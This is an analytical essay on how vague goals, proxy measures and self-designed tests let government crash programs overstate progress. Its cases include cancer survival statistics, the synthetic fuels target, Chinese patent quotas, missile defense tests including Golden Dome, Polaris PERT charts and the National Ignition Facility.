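The missing tests eventually affected the goal as well. In the early 2000s some researchers began to hope for a vaccine that would keep the virus at a low level and delay AIDS, even if it didn't prevent infection. Yaqub points out that this more modest goal is harder to test. AIDS may take ten years to appear, and trial participants who catch HIV should receive drugs, which hide the vaccine's effect. A weak vaccine also needs a much larger trial. If 3% of unvaccinated people catch the virus during a trial, researchers need roughly 480 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a vaccine that prevents 80% of infections. To detect one that prevents 30%, they need about 4,800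 per group.

HIV drugs are a useful comparison because they targeted the same virus in the same decades. Developers could give a drug to people already infected and measure the virus in their blood within weeks. Drug combinations now reduce it to undetectable levels.

Yaqub also compared HIV with 33 other diseases and concluded that the safety of experiments in people and the availability of a good animal model largely explain which diseases have vaccines. This reasoning may be circular, because researchers may call an animal model good partly because it led to a vaccine. Yaqub offers the result only as a tentative first step.

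### Vague goals in ordinary agencies

Direct evidence on government work comes from two studies of American federal agencies. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, defined goal ambiguity as the room that a goal leaves for interpretation. They divided it into several kinds, and Lee explains how they measured the three that matter most here:

- for vague instructions, they divided the pages of rules an agency had issued by the pages of law it administered, on the theory that vaguer laws need more rules;
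- for vague standards of success, they took the share of an agency's performance indicators that were subjective or counted workload rather than results;
- for unclear priorities, they combined the number of its long-term goals with the number of its yearly targets.

The scores for standards of success seem the most reliable. A second coder independently scored 20 of the agencies, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91. The scores also agreed moderately well with GAO's clarity grades for 24 agencies' performance plans. The measure of vague instructions is less reliable, because officials who like having discretion may choose not to write rules, which would make an agency with a very vague law look clear.

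Agencies funded by the government rather than by fees had vaguer goals of all three kinds. Those with complex problems had vaguer instructions and standards, and those facing competing demands from interest groups had less clear priorities. Lee used the same scores for 115 agencies and found that those receiving more attention from Congress, the president and the news media tended to have vaguer standards of success and less clear priorities. A crash program usually has a hard problem, public money and much attention, so on this evidence one should expect its goal to be vague. Apollo had all of these too but kept a sharp goal, so leaders can evidently resist this tendency.

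In *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, their other 2005 study, Chun and Rainey compared the scores with a 2000 survey of federal employees that covered managers' effectiveness, customer service, productivity and the quality of work. They found that all four were worse where instructions or standards of success were vaguer, even after allowing for many other differences between agencies. Agencies with unclear priorities also had less effective managers.

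This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The employees rated their own agencies, so the study itself relied on a proxy for performance. Agencies with difficult problems may have both vague goals and poor results, and statistical controls may not fully account for this. Most of these agencies also do routine work, which is very different from building a missile shield.

### What the models leave out

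The two-task example set the engineer's satisfaction from each unit of safety work at 1. In practice, that satisfaction depends largely on professional norms, meaning what engineers, doctors or scientists learn to regard as decent work and would be ashamed to skip. Norms can matter as much as pay. If the engineer's satisfaction is 1.5 instead of 1, a bonus of 1 for output leaves safety effort at 0.67, the same as with a satisfaction of 1 and no bonus. Wilson thought that craft agencies depend heavily on such norms because their managers cannot watch the work.

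But unclear goals may weaken the norms. Jung and Rainey (2011), in *Organizational goal characteristics and public duty motivation in U.S. federal agencies*, compared agencies' goals with a 2005 survey that asked employees whether duty as a public employee motivated them to do a good job. Where goals were more ambiguous, employees were less likely to say that it did. In the example, if the engineer's satisfaction from both tasks falls from 1 to 0.5, effort without a bonus halves and the best bonus rises from zero to 0.25. So managers may depend more on bonuses in the programs with the worst measures. Secrecy could make this worse, since scientists on a secret project have few outside colleagues whose good opinion they might lose.

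The models also simplify the sponsor. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe one employer who knows what the work is worth, and they think their model suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A crash program may last a decade, under several governments, for a coalition that never agreed on what it wanted. An employer in the model hires nobody when the work is not worth its cost, whereas a government often has a soft budget constraint, meaning it cannot refuse more money to a project it ought to stop.

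## Substitute measures: cancer survival, barrels of fuel and patents

The National Cancer Act of 1971 did not define the conquest of cancer, but the National Cancer Institute still had to show what it was achieving with roughly $1 billion a year. In the mid-1980s it emphasized five-year survival, the share of patients who are alive five years after their diagnosis. Congress heard testimony that the national rate was about to reach 50%. Five-year survival seemed a sensible measure of progress because better treatment raises it, but earlier diagnosis also raises it, even when no patient lives longer.

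### How survival can rise while deaths stay the same

A man whose cancer is diagnosed from symptoms at 67 and who dies at 70 does not count as a five-year survivor. If a scan had found the tumor at 64 and treatment had not prolonged his life, he would have died on the same day but counted as a five-year survivor, because he lived six years after diagnosis. Statisticians call this effect lead-time bias.

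Earlier diagnosis alone can greatly raise a group's five-year survival rate. If 100 patients learn of their cancer from symptoms and 12 die in each of the first five years, five-year survival is 40%. If doctors diagnose all of them three years earlier and nothing else changes, only the 24 who die within two years of their symptoms die within five years of diagnosis. Survival rises to 76%, although each patient's date of death is unchanged.

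Screening also finds slow tumors that would never have caused symptoms, and counting them raises the survival rate without preventing any deaths. This is known as length bias. If doctors add 50 people with harmless tumors to the original 100 patients, the survival rate rises from 40% to 60% (90 out of 150), but 60 people still die.

Comparing patients whose disease has reached the same stage helps with lead time, but better scanners can then raise the survival rate at each stage without anyone living longer. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with early cancer survive, and 30 of 100 with advanced cancer do. A better scanner shows that 20 of the "early" patients, of whom 10 will survive, have advanced disease. Early-stage survival rises from 80% to 88% (70 of 80) and late-stage survival from 30% to 33% (40 of 120), while the total number of survivors stays at 110.

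Mortality, the number of cancer deaths each year per 100,000 people, is not distorted by these effects because it does not depend on when doctors diagnose cancer or how many harmless tumors they find. It does rise as a population ages, so statisticians usually adjust for age. They calculate the death rate in each age group, then average those rates using the age mix of one fixed population, such as that of the United States in 1980.

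### The dispute over progress

In May 1986 two biostatisticians used this measure to argue that the United States was losing the war on cancer. Bailar and Smith (1986), in *Progress Against Cancer?*, showed how much the choice of statistic mattered:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cancer deaths | 1962–82 | up 56%, from 278,562 to 433,795 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 1962–82 | up 25%, from 151.0 to 188.8 |
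| Deaths per 100,000, adjusted for age | 1962–82 | up 8.7%, from 170.2 to 185.1 |
| Five-year relative survival | patients diagnosed 1973–78 | up from 46.8% to 49.2% |

Relative survival adjusts for deaths from other causes by dividing the share of patients who survive by the share of similar people in the general population who do. The survival figures covered only white patients. Without this adjustment, they rose from 38.5% to 40.1%.

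Bailar and Smith had evidence that early diagnosis could make cancer statistics misleading. In randomized trials of lung cancer screening, doctors found more cancers in the screened group, found them earlier and reported much better survival, but about as many people died as in the unscreened group. In 1974 many women went for mammograms after the wives of the president and vice president disclosed that they had breast cancer. Reported cases peaked that year with no matching change in deaths.

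Bailar and Smith chose age-adjusted mortality for all cancers as the best single measure, partly because it stops anyone from picking favorable cases. Some colleagues wanted to leave out lung cancer, which was rising because of smoking. Leaving it out turned an 8% rise in mortality since 1950 into a 13% fall. But if lung cancer is left out for reasons unrelated to treatment, stomach and cervical cancer should be left out too, since causes other than treatment had driven their decline. With all three left out, mortality had changed by less than 1%. They concluded that 35 years of work on treatment had been a "qualified failure" and that research should shift toward prevention.

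Vincent DeVita, the institute's director, and David Korn of Stanford replied that the mortality figures were out of date, because the deaths of 1982 reflected diagnosis and treatment mostly from 1972 to 1975, before doctors had adopted newer therapies. Bailar and Smith answered that most cancer deaths come within two or three years of diagnosis, so major gains should already have been visible. The main exception, breast cancer, accounted for 9% of cancer deaths.

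Deborah del Junco and John Annegers at the University of Texas made a better objection, that a single average hid opposite trends in different age groups. Between 1950 and 1980, cancer deaths fell by 31% among people aged 30 to 34 and rose by 21% among those aged 65 to 69. They suspected that part of the rise among the old occurred because doctors had become more accurate at identifying causes of death. Bailar and Smith replied that the fall among the young was only about 8 deaths per 100,000, while the rise among the old was 125. They also rejected counting years of life lost before 65, because that measure gives no weight to deaths at 65 or older. This part of the dispute was about values. Someone who thinks a death at 32 is a much greater loss than one at 67 could accept every figure and still see more progress than Bailar and Smith did.

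### The auditors' review

A congressional subcommittee had asked GAO in 1985 whether the survival gains were real. For GAO's *Cancer Patient Survival* (1987), the auditors interviewed specialists on 12 cancers, at two cancer centers for each, about changes in detection and treatment. They then compared the answers with trends in new cases and deaths. Their results for six of the cancers, with survival rates for white patients, were:

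| Cancer | Reported five-year survival, 1950 | Reported, 1982 | GAO's view of the real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 43% | 71.1% | moderate, considerably less than reported |
| Breast | 60% | 74.6% | slight, considerably less than reported |
| Bladder | 53% | 77.3% | moderate |
| Leukemias | 10% | 33% | dramatic for acute types, slight or none for chronic |
| Lung | 6% | 11.6% | slight for small-cell cancer, none for the rest |
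| Stomach | 12% | 15.7% | none |

GAO found some real improvement in survival for every cancer except stomach cancer, but the largest gains were in rarer cancers. The size of a reported gain was a poor guide to real progress. Survival rose more for prostate cancer than for the leukemias, even though chemotherapy had made some leukemias curable that had always been fatal.

The comparison with new cases and deaths could not settle whether patients were surviving longer. If more people get a cancer and deaths do not rise, patients probably are, but recorded cases also rise without more deaths when doctors find more harmless tumors. GAO therefore relied heavily on the judgment of the specialists, who often disagreed. One thought harmless growths explained most of the reported gain in bladder cancer survival.

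The health department, replying for the institute, called the biases "of almost academic interest" and the review "opinion, not fact". It complained, correctly, that GAO had not estimated the size of the biases. The auditors said that no single study could do so for many cancers. The department also worried that a gloomy report would make patients think treatment was pointless, but it agreed to describe the biases in its annual cancer statistics from 1987 on.

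### Two deadlines for conquering cancer

The institute set its goal for the future in terms of the death rate, which is much harder to inflate than survival. *The Next Fifteen Years*, from the Association of Community Cancer Centers (ACCC), describes a plan to halve the 1980 cancer death rate by 2000, with half the reduction coming from prevention and screening and the rest from treatment. The institute was therefore promising to lower mortality while using survival to show its progress so far. Bailar and Smith noticed this and thought the goal would require an unprecedented fall in deaths.

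An official report excerpted in The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer policy, also stated the goal more loosely, as halving the "projected" death rate. If the rate in 1980 was 100 and forecasters expected it to reach 110 by 2000, the target would rise from 50 to 55 without anyone announcing a change.

*Progress Toward Year 2000 Goal Slow* (The Cancer Letter, 1990) reported that progress was slow by January 1990, but that the institute's advisers thought it too early to judge because their data ended in 1987. Peter Greenwald, who led the institute's prevention work, regretted that people had focused on the mortality projections rather than on the behavior changes needed to achieve them.

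Cancer mortality peaked in 1991 and then fell by less than 1% a year through the 1990s, according to *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem* in Issues in Science and Technology. By 2000 it was therefore less than 9% below its peak, and the improvement on 1980 was even smaller. The Department of Health and Human Services set a more modest target for 2010, a 21% cut from the 1999 rate.

Estimates of the early decline in cancer mortality differed. *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997) updated the 1986 analysis and found a fall of 1% from 1991 to 1994. The National Cancer Institute (1997) had earlier calculated that mortality had fallen 2.6% since 1991. The size of a small change in mortality can depend on the years and the standard population that an analyst chooses, though neither choice could have turned a 9% fall into a 50% fall.

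In February 2003 a new director, Andrew von Eschenbach, announced a bolder goal, "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015." He did so unexpectedly during remarks to the advisory board, and in June he told its members that the goal was not unrealistic, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003). Senator Arlen Specter later asked what it would take to meet the goal five years sooner. The institute answered with an account of the money it would need, which von Eschenbach published in July 2005.

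Taken literally, this goal was testable, and the country missed it. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) projects about 626,000 American cancer deaths this year. The deadline was of little use as a measure because nobody could tell in 2003 or 2008 whether the program was on course.

Yet progress against cancer since 1991 has been much greater than Bailar and Smith's readers might have expected. By 2023 the death rate had fallen 34% from its peak, according to the American Cancer Society's *People Are Now Living Longer After a Cancer Diagnosis*. The society attributes the decline largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Five-year survival has risen from 63% in the 1990s to 70%. For lung cancer that has spread only to nearby tissue, it rose from 20% to 37%.

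The decline in cancer deaths supports both sides of the 1986 dispute. Reductions in smoking contributed a great deal, as Bailar and Smith had predicted, and treatments improved, as DeVita had predicted. The survival figures are more believable now because deaths have also fallen.

### A target in barrels

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's target was an amount of fuel, which, unlike cancer survival rates, could not be inflated by changes in diagnosis. Congress created the corporation in the Energy Security Act of June 1980, after oil prices had soared, to finance plants that would make oil and gas from coal and shale. The act called energy security "essential to the health of the national economy", as *A Billion Here A Billion There* (1980) quotes it, and set a production goal equivalent to 500,000 barrels of crude oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992.

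EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* traces the first figure to the amount of oil the American military used each day, so it seems to have had little to do with how much fuel would make the country secure. The proposal then grew into an $88 billion commitment to build a whole industry.

At the start of 1983 only two major plants were under construction, a coal-to-gas plant in North Dakota and a shale plant in Colorado. Resources' *Synfuels* (1983) pointed out that both had begun before the Synthetic Fuels Corporation existed and that together they would produce the equivalent of 32,000 barrels a day. That February the Congressional Research Service (1983) thought even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement. In 1984 the corporation had contracts for 9,500 barrels a day, about 2% of the 500,000 target, according to GAO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress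 in aiding synthetic fuels development*. The corporation planned to commit up to $14.8 billion to about 12 projects producing 132,000 barrels a day. At the same assistance per barrel of daily output, reaching the target would have taken about $56 billion.

Energy security means that an embargo or a jump in prices would do the country little harm. It depends on how much oil the country uses, where it buys it, how much it stores and how quickly it could switch to something else. Domestic synthetic fuel is only one way to improve it, and a costly one when imported oil is cheap. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, each barrel of synthetic fuel was worth much less to the country but still counted fully toward the target. In George Baker's terms, the angle between the measure and the purpose had widened, meaning that the two were less closely aligned.

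Resources' *The Death of Synfuels* argued in retrospect that the program should have aimed mainly at learning and that the production target "merely distorted the effort". Suppose one program builds many copies of a familiar plant and makes 500,000 barrels a day, while another builds small plants of five types and makes 50,000. Measured against the production target, the first program does ten times better. But the second program's managers would learn which type to expand in an emergency, much as an air force learns from flying several prototypes.

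The target had some merit, however. Large plants take years to build, so a country that had only learned how to make the fuel could still suffer badly in a sudden embargo. The target also made it obvious within three years that the program was far from on track to meet it. The corporation closed in April 1986, whereas a program whose stated goal was learning could probably have claimed success for longer.

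### Patents by the end of the year

China used patents as a measure of innovation, which is harder to define than fuel production or cancer survival. In *China's Government-Set Patent Targets and Performance Indicators*, Prud'homme counted more than 10 patent targets set by the central government and more than 150 set by provinces and cities, mostly for 2015. Some lacked important quality criteria. The targets emphasized a few simple totals, such as applications filed and patents granted.

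A local official who is short of a patent target in November can do little to make inventors more creative by December 31. But the official can raise the number of applications by pressing companies and universities to file unfinished work, split one invention into several applications or send in trivial ones.

Zhen Sun and colleagues looked for this behavior in Chinese patent filings at home and in the United States, in a study published in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2021. Filings surged at the end of the year, and applications from those weeks received fewer forward citations, which are references from later patents and a rough sign of an invention's importance. The team concluded that the targets had led applicants to "game the system", according to China IPR's *The End-of-Year Patenting Rush and Innovation in China* (2021), written by one of its members.

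The citations matter because a rush alone might be harmless. Many people finish work just before a deadline, and if inventors had only moved good applications from January to December, quality should have held up. Citations are also a substitute measure, but they were informative because nobody was rewarding officials for them. The targets may not be the only cause of the rush, since local officials also compete for promotion, which gives them reason to want a high total by the end of the year.

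The government has since tried to count patents of higher quality. The 2021–25 national plan aimed to raise the number of "high-value" invention patents from 6.3 to 12 per 10,000 people. According to Mathys & Squire (2022), a firm of patent attorneys, a patent can qualify by, for example, winning a state award or securing a relatively large loan. Schwegman's *China Releases Patent Office Budget* (2021) reports that the patent office expected at least 3 million applications in 2021 but only 6 million over three years, which would mean a sharp drop after 2021.

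The new indicator should be harder to satisfy with junk, because a lender has money at stake. But a local government that wants to meet its target could pressure a state-owned bank into making the loan, and the lender's judgment would then be less informative. Chinese planners have also set numerical targets for the adoption of AI.

### When a substitute stays informative

A substitute measure works best when the easiest way to improve it also serves the goal. Patent counts are a poor substitute because officials can file a bad patent far more easily than they can encourage a good invention. Cancer mortality is better, since lowering it requires preventing deaths, unless doctors start recording different causes on death certificates.

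Having outsiders collect the numbers helps prevent cheating, but it doesn't correct a misleading measure. GAO thought the institute's survival registry was fairly accurate, with good checks for missing and duplicate cases, so an independent agency using the same definition would have reported the same misleading gains.

A second measure with different flaws can catch what the first one misses. Cancer survival responds quickly but can shift when diagnosis changes, while mortality responds slowly but is hard to distort. When survival rises and deaths do not fall, sponsors should find out why before claiming progress. The comparison works only if sponsors choose both measures in advance and report them together. Otherwise officials can pick whichever one looks better each year.

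A substitute measure also has to keep tracking the goal when conditions change. Barrels of synthetic fuel were a reasonable, if crude, measure of energy security when oil was expensive and people expected it to stay that way. Congress could have tied the target to the price of imported oil, or required a new decision when the price fell by a certain amount.

The best protection against a misleading substitute measure is an occasional experiment that measures the goal directly. Lung and breast cancer screening both led doctors to find tumors earlier, but survival statistics could not show whether either saved lives. Trials that counted deaths found little or no benefit from the lung screening of the time, whereas trials in New York and Sweden showed that mammography could prevent at least 30% of breast cancer deaths among women over 50. After such a trial, the number of women over 50 who have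 mammograms becomes a useful yearly measure, because researchers know roughly how many deaths each additional thousand screenings should prevent.

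## How tests and milestones are gamed: missile defense and fusion

The office that runs a crash program usually designs its own tests, chooses the conditions and writes the reports, and its budget depends on the results. Officials in that position can make a program look more successful than it is in at least five ways:

- choosing an easy milestone, which they can reach without progress on the hard part of the problem;
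- arranging the test, so that conditions are kinder than those the technology will meet in use;
- redefining success, by changing what counts as a pass or never settling it;
- reporting selectively, by publicizing good results and leaving out or delaying bad ones;
- offering orderly management as proof of progress, by pointing to signed contracts, spent money and tidy charts.

Most of these practices have innocent forms. Engineers sensibly start with easy tests, as NASA did in Apollo, but sponsors can mistakenly give a pass on an easy test as much weight as a pass on a hard one. Suppose a sponsor thinks a design has a 50% chance of working. If sound designs pass a demanding test 70% of the time and unsound ones 10%, a pass should raise the sponsor's confidence to 88%. If sound designs pass an easy test 95% of the time and unsound ones 80%, a pass should raise it only to 54%.

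### The Homing Overlay Experiment

Early missile interceptors carried nuclear explosives because nobody could steer them accurately enough to hit a warhead. In 1976 the Army began planning an experiment to show that an interceptor could find a warhead by its heat and destroy it by collision. It flew four tests in 1983 and 1984, launching each target from California and each interceptor from Kwajalein in the Pacific. The fourth interceptor hit its target. *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (The Eagle, 2007), an Army account, calls this the first success of its kind.

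In 1993 the New York Times reported that officials had rigged that fourth test. Its sources included four former Reagan administration officials, who said the program had fed the Soviet Union false data, some of which had also misled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*. One scientist said Congress had asked no questions because "the hit looked beautiful."

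GAO investigated in 1994 and found that the Army had planned a deception, but for the first two tests rather than the fourth. It had been ready to make a near miss look like a hit to impress the Soviet Union. The plan did not affect either result, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third test, having never told Congress about it. Records from the fourth test showed that the interceptor had followed its own sensor rather than a beacon on the target, and that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target.

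GAO therefore rejected the central allegation, but it also found that the Pentagon had made the target easier to see in infrared and had not told Congress that either. GAO considered the change reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work. The change still mattered to anyone deciding whether to pay for a missile shield, since an enemy would not make its warheads easier to see. The deception plan also shows a risk in programs that grow out of rivalry. Congress and the Soviet Union were watching the same tests, so a trick meant for the Soviets could easily have fooled Congress.

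### A decision without its tests

SDI officials originally planned to run integrated tests, in which prototype hardware, software and human operators work together in real time, before the president decided in 1993 whether to deploy the first phase of the shield. GAO's *Stable Design and Adequate Testing Must Precede Decision to Deploy* (1990) reported that officials had kept the 1993 date but no longer expected to run these tests before it. They said they could still support the decision, though with less information and more risk. The officials had some excuse, because Congress had given them 20% less than the minimum they said they needed, and they had just added Brilliant Pebbles to the design, which made much of the earlier testing irrelevant.

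Since nobody could stage a missile attack, much of the evidence had to come from computer simulation. In 1992, GAO acknowledged that simulations were the only way to estimate how a whole Brilliant Pebbles constellation would perform, but warned Congress that they relied on many unproven assumptions and did not show that the system could be built.

Officials could test single interceptors, and they claimed success in five of the seven tests they ran between 1990 and 1992. GAO compared the test plans with the results and found that officials had "inaccurately described some results of four of the seven tests", according to Environment Hawaii's *STARS and SDI Programs Come In For Hits from GAO, Congressman* (1993). The newsletter itself accused officials of lying to Congress in at least one case, while GAO called the claims "overstated" in its title. GAO's finding does not mean that four tests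 failed. An interceptor can miss its target and still teach engineers a great deal, so if nobody has defined success in writing beforehand, officials can honestly call almost any flight a success.

### The first national missile defense flight

In space there is no air to slow a light object, so a balloon travels alongside a heavy warhead and an interceptor has to tell them apart. In June 1997 the Pentagon flew a Boeing infrared sensor past a mock warhead and several decoys to see whether it could collect the data needed to distinguish them, with no attempt at an intercept. Software from another contractor, TRW, then compared each object's signal, on the ground, with the features engineers expected of a warhead or a decoy, and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. TRW reported that the software ranked the mock warhead first.

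Boeing and TRW called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent". According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), the sensor ran 20 to 30% hotter than intended, its power supply created noise, and it often detected targets that were not there. Before the flight, Boeing knew about the cooling and power problems and had decided not to judge the sensor against most of its own numerical requirements. Boeing officials defended the word "excellent" by saying they knew of no other sensor that could have produced useful data under such conditions.

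TRW based its result on about one-third of the signals. The company left out most signals from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating, and trimmed the reference data to match. The contractors said they had told the project office about this in August 1997, but they did not put it in writing until April 1998, after officials and criminal investigators had asked questions. TRW said a later version of the software had analyzed more of the signals and also picked the warhead. GAO found no such analysis in the August report.

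The auditors concluded that the contractors had disclosed enough for the project office to understand what had happened, but that words like "excellent" invited misunderstanding. They did not settle whether the software worked. A panel of scientists had reached much the same results as TRW, but it used data that the contractors had already processed. In *Ghosroy Final Letter*, Ghosroy, GAO's lead technical analyst, told the congressman who had requested the review that it was biased toward the contractors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, the Pentagon's spokesman said the findings no longer mattered because the program had dropped the Boeing and TRW design in 1998.

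The program also simplified its later tests. An independent panel advised that hitting a warhead was hard enough without decoys, and the program manager cut the decoys in the early intercept tests to one large balloon. This was good engineering advice, but it meant that a hit in those tests would provide little evidence about the problem that the 1997 flight had raised.

### An 88 percent success rate

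In 2002 the head of the Missile Defense Agency, General Ronald Kadish, told Congress that interceptors hit their targets 88% of the time once they reached the "endgame", the last seconds of the approach. He argued that many of the failures happened earlier in the flight because of poor quality control. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Assessment of the MDA's 'Endgame Success' Argument* disputed this.

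Suppose a program flies 16 interceptors, 8 fail before the endgame, and 7 of the other 8 hit. Leaving out the early failures raises the success rate from 44% to 88%. Kadish had a reasonable point, since the final collision was the new and difficult part and engineers know how to fix faulty rockets, but a city under attack needs the whole interceptor to work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longstanding critic of missile defense, said the actual tests gave no meaningful evidence of feasibility however anyone counted the results. It also objected to the agency's decision to classify information about future intercept tests, which would make the agency's claims nearly impossible to check.

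The tests did become harder. In 2017 the ground-based system hit an intercontinental-range target for the first time, and the Missile Defense Agency's director called the test realistic, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. The agency had planned to test a new radar in Alaska, built to tell warheads from decoys, against such a target in fiscal 2022. That test took place in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency's long-range radar tracks ICBM test target for first time* (2025).

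### Golden Dome

That radar is part of Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. The order called for protection against every kind of missile attack from rogue states and major powers. In May 2025 Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be complete within three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

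General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, gave the first public details of a narrower plan in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A first stage, due in 2028, will link existing weapons and sensors to defend against rogue states and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, will rely on newer technology such as directed energy. The narrower goal is easier to test, because a test range can imitate a few missiles from a small country much better than an all-out Russian attack. But the date that Trump set for the whole shield now applies to a much easier first stage. A testable goal would also need to include how many missiles, and of what kind, the system must stop. In January 2026, congressional appropriators asked for performance metrics and a finalized architecture,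 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*.

Cost estimates differ because there is no agreed design. CBO, the budget office that serves Congress, estimated in May 2026 that a system like the one in the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein's estimate is $185 billion over ten years. He told lawmakers that outsiders simply multiply the cost of older systems (NPR, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026), but the program's defenders declined to say exactly how they disagreed (Defense One, *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate*, 2026). The Pentagon refused CBO's request for briefings, and CBO said this lack of detail made the cost of the system the government has in mind "impossible to estimate" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog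 Says*, 2026).

Interceptors in orbit account for about 60% of CBO's total. Satellites circle the Earth, so only a few are near any given launch site at one time. CBO's 7,800 interceptors could engage only ten targets at once, or one target for every 780 interceptors, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. Guetlein has said he will not buy this layer if it proves unaffordable. Without it, CBO's figure would fall to roughly $480 billion, still far above Guetlein's, though CBO's covers twice as many years.

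The space interceptors do have a staged test plan. Aerospace America (2026) reports that 12 companies are competing through four "gates":

| Gate | What a company must show |
|---|---|
| 1 | a design and working components |
| 2 | a system that can go into space |
| 3 | that it works in space |
| 4 | that it works with the rest of Golden Dome |

The companies passed the first gate in August 2026 with ground tests, although they did not all have to demonstrate the same things. At the second, due to start in 2027, each must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space. The Space Force will pay $126 million to every team that succeeds and another $40 million to the first. Paying for results that get harder at each step is sensible, but the extra prize rewards speed, which is easier to observe than quality. In describing the gates, Guetlein did not mention decoys or an enemy trying to defeat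 the interceptor.

Guetlein has also announced two large tests of the wider system, one of them at White Sands in New Mexico in June. His deputy said the tests were designed to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Guetlein told reporters that the tests showed the parts would be effective against current threats, but did not identify the equipment. He conceded that the White Sands test was "a fraction" of what the program must do by 2028.

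In November another deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that the command system had "passed with flying colors", again with few specifics (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). Holmes also tried to reassure by saying that the program had committed all of its funding, which is evidence of efficient contracting but not of whether the shield will work. Senate appropriators have since proposed an independent cost estimate, while the Pentagon's own test office has been under orders to shrink since May 2025 (GAO, 2026).

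### The Polaris charts

The Navy's Polaris program, which built the first American ballistic missile for submarines, showed how persuasive good management can be. Its Special Projects Office became famous for a planning method called PERT, short for Program Evaluation and Review Technique. Planners listed every task and which tasks had to wait for others. For each they collected an optimistic estimate a, a likely one m and a pessimistic one b, and calculated:

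expected time = (a + 4m + b) / 6

A task with estimates of 4, 6 and 14 weeks got an expected time of 7 weeks. The planners then added the times along every chain of tasks and used the longest total to estimate when the project would finish.

The method systematically underestimates how long a program will take. Suppose two tasks are each equally likely to take 6 or 10 weeks, and a third cannot start until both are done. Each averages 8 weeks, so the chart shows the third starting in week 8. But both finish in 6 weeks only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the third must wait until week 10, so its average start is week 9. A large program has many such junctions, and the delays add up.

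The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky studied the program for *The Polaris System Development* (1972) and found that its technical officers made little use of PERT. The charts were still very useful, because visitors from the Navy, the Pentagon and Congress saw them, concluded that the office had everything under control and left it alone. Sapolsky argued that PERT did not have to work to serve this purpose, as long as the right people believed in it for long enough.

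The Polaris missile worked. In July 1960 the submarine *George Washington* fired two from underwater, and in 1962 another submarine fired one with a live nuclear warhead, which exploded over the Pacific. The Navy had made its first milestone easier by accepting a range of 1,200 nautical miles for the first version instead of the 1,500 it wanted. Anyone could see that the range was shorter, and the second version reached 1,500. The program's PERT charts may have helped by keeping meddlers away from competent engineers. But in the early 1960s the Pentagon and NASA began to require PERT from their contractors, so programs with no missile to fire could present the same kind of charts.

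### The National Ignition Facility

Fusion research has had a threshold that was much harder to blur. The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse. The goal is ignition, the point at which heat from the fusion reactions drives further fusion. In 1997 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences set a numerical test for ignition, requiring the capsule to release more energy than the laser delivers to the target.

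The laboratory's ignition campaign had a deadline of September 30, 2012. Computer simulations had predicted that the facility would reach ignition, but by that date its best shots had released only a few thousand joules, several hundred times less than the nearly two million the laser delivered. The shortfall was too large to hide with careful wording. In December 2012, the Department of Energy told Congress it was too early to say whether the facility could achieve ignition at all.

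In February 2014 the laboratory's physicists reported in *Nature* that two shots had achieved "fuel gain", meaning that fusion had released more energy than the fuel had absorbed. Most of the laser's energy never reaches the fuel, because the metal cylinder and the capsule's outer shell absorb it. The better shot released about 17,000 joules, which was more than the fuel had absorbed but less than 1% of what the laser had supplied. The result was a real scientific advance, and the paper's title named the quantity correctly, but some news reports said that the laboratory had got more energy out than it had put in.

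| Shot | Fusion energy | Share of the laser energy | Share of the electricity used (about 300 million joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 0.017 million joules | 0.9% | 0.006% |
| August 2021 | 1.3 million joules | 70% | 0.4% |
| December 2022 | 3.15 million joules | 154% | 1% |

In 2022 the physicists argued that the August 2021 shot had already ignited by a physical criterion, because fusion heated the fuel faster than the fuel lost heat. That is arguably a better definition of ignition than the academy's 1997 threshold, but the government did not announce ignition until a shot passed that threshold on December 5, 2022.

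### How much a number helps

Using a number does not by itself prevent gaming. The interceptors had an 88% success rate, but Kadish's agency chose which tests to count after seeing the results. The fusion threshold was harder to game because outsiders had defined it, 15 years before the deadline, as the ratio of energy out to laser energy in. The laboratory proposed other ratios, but anyone with the published energies could still calculate the original one.

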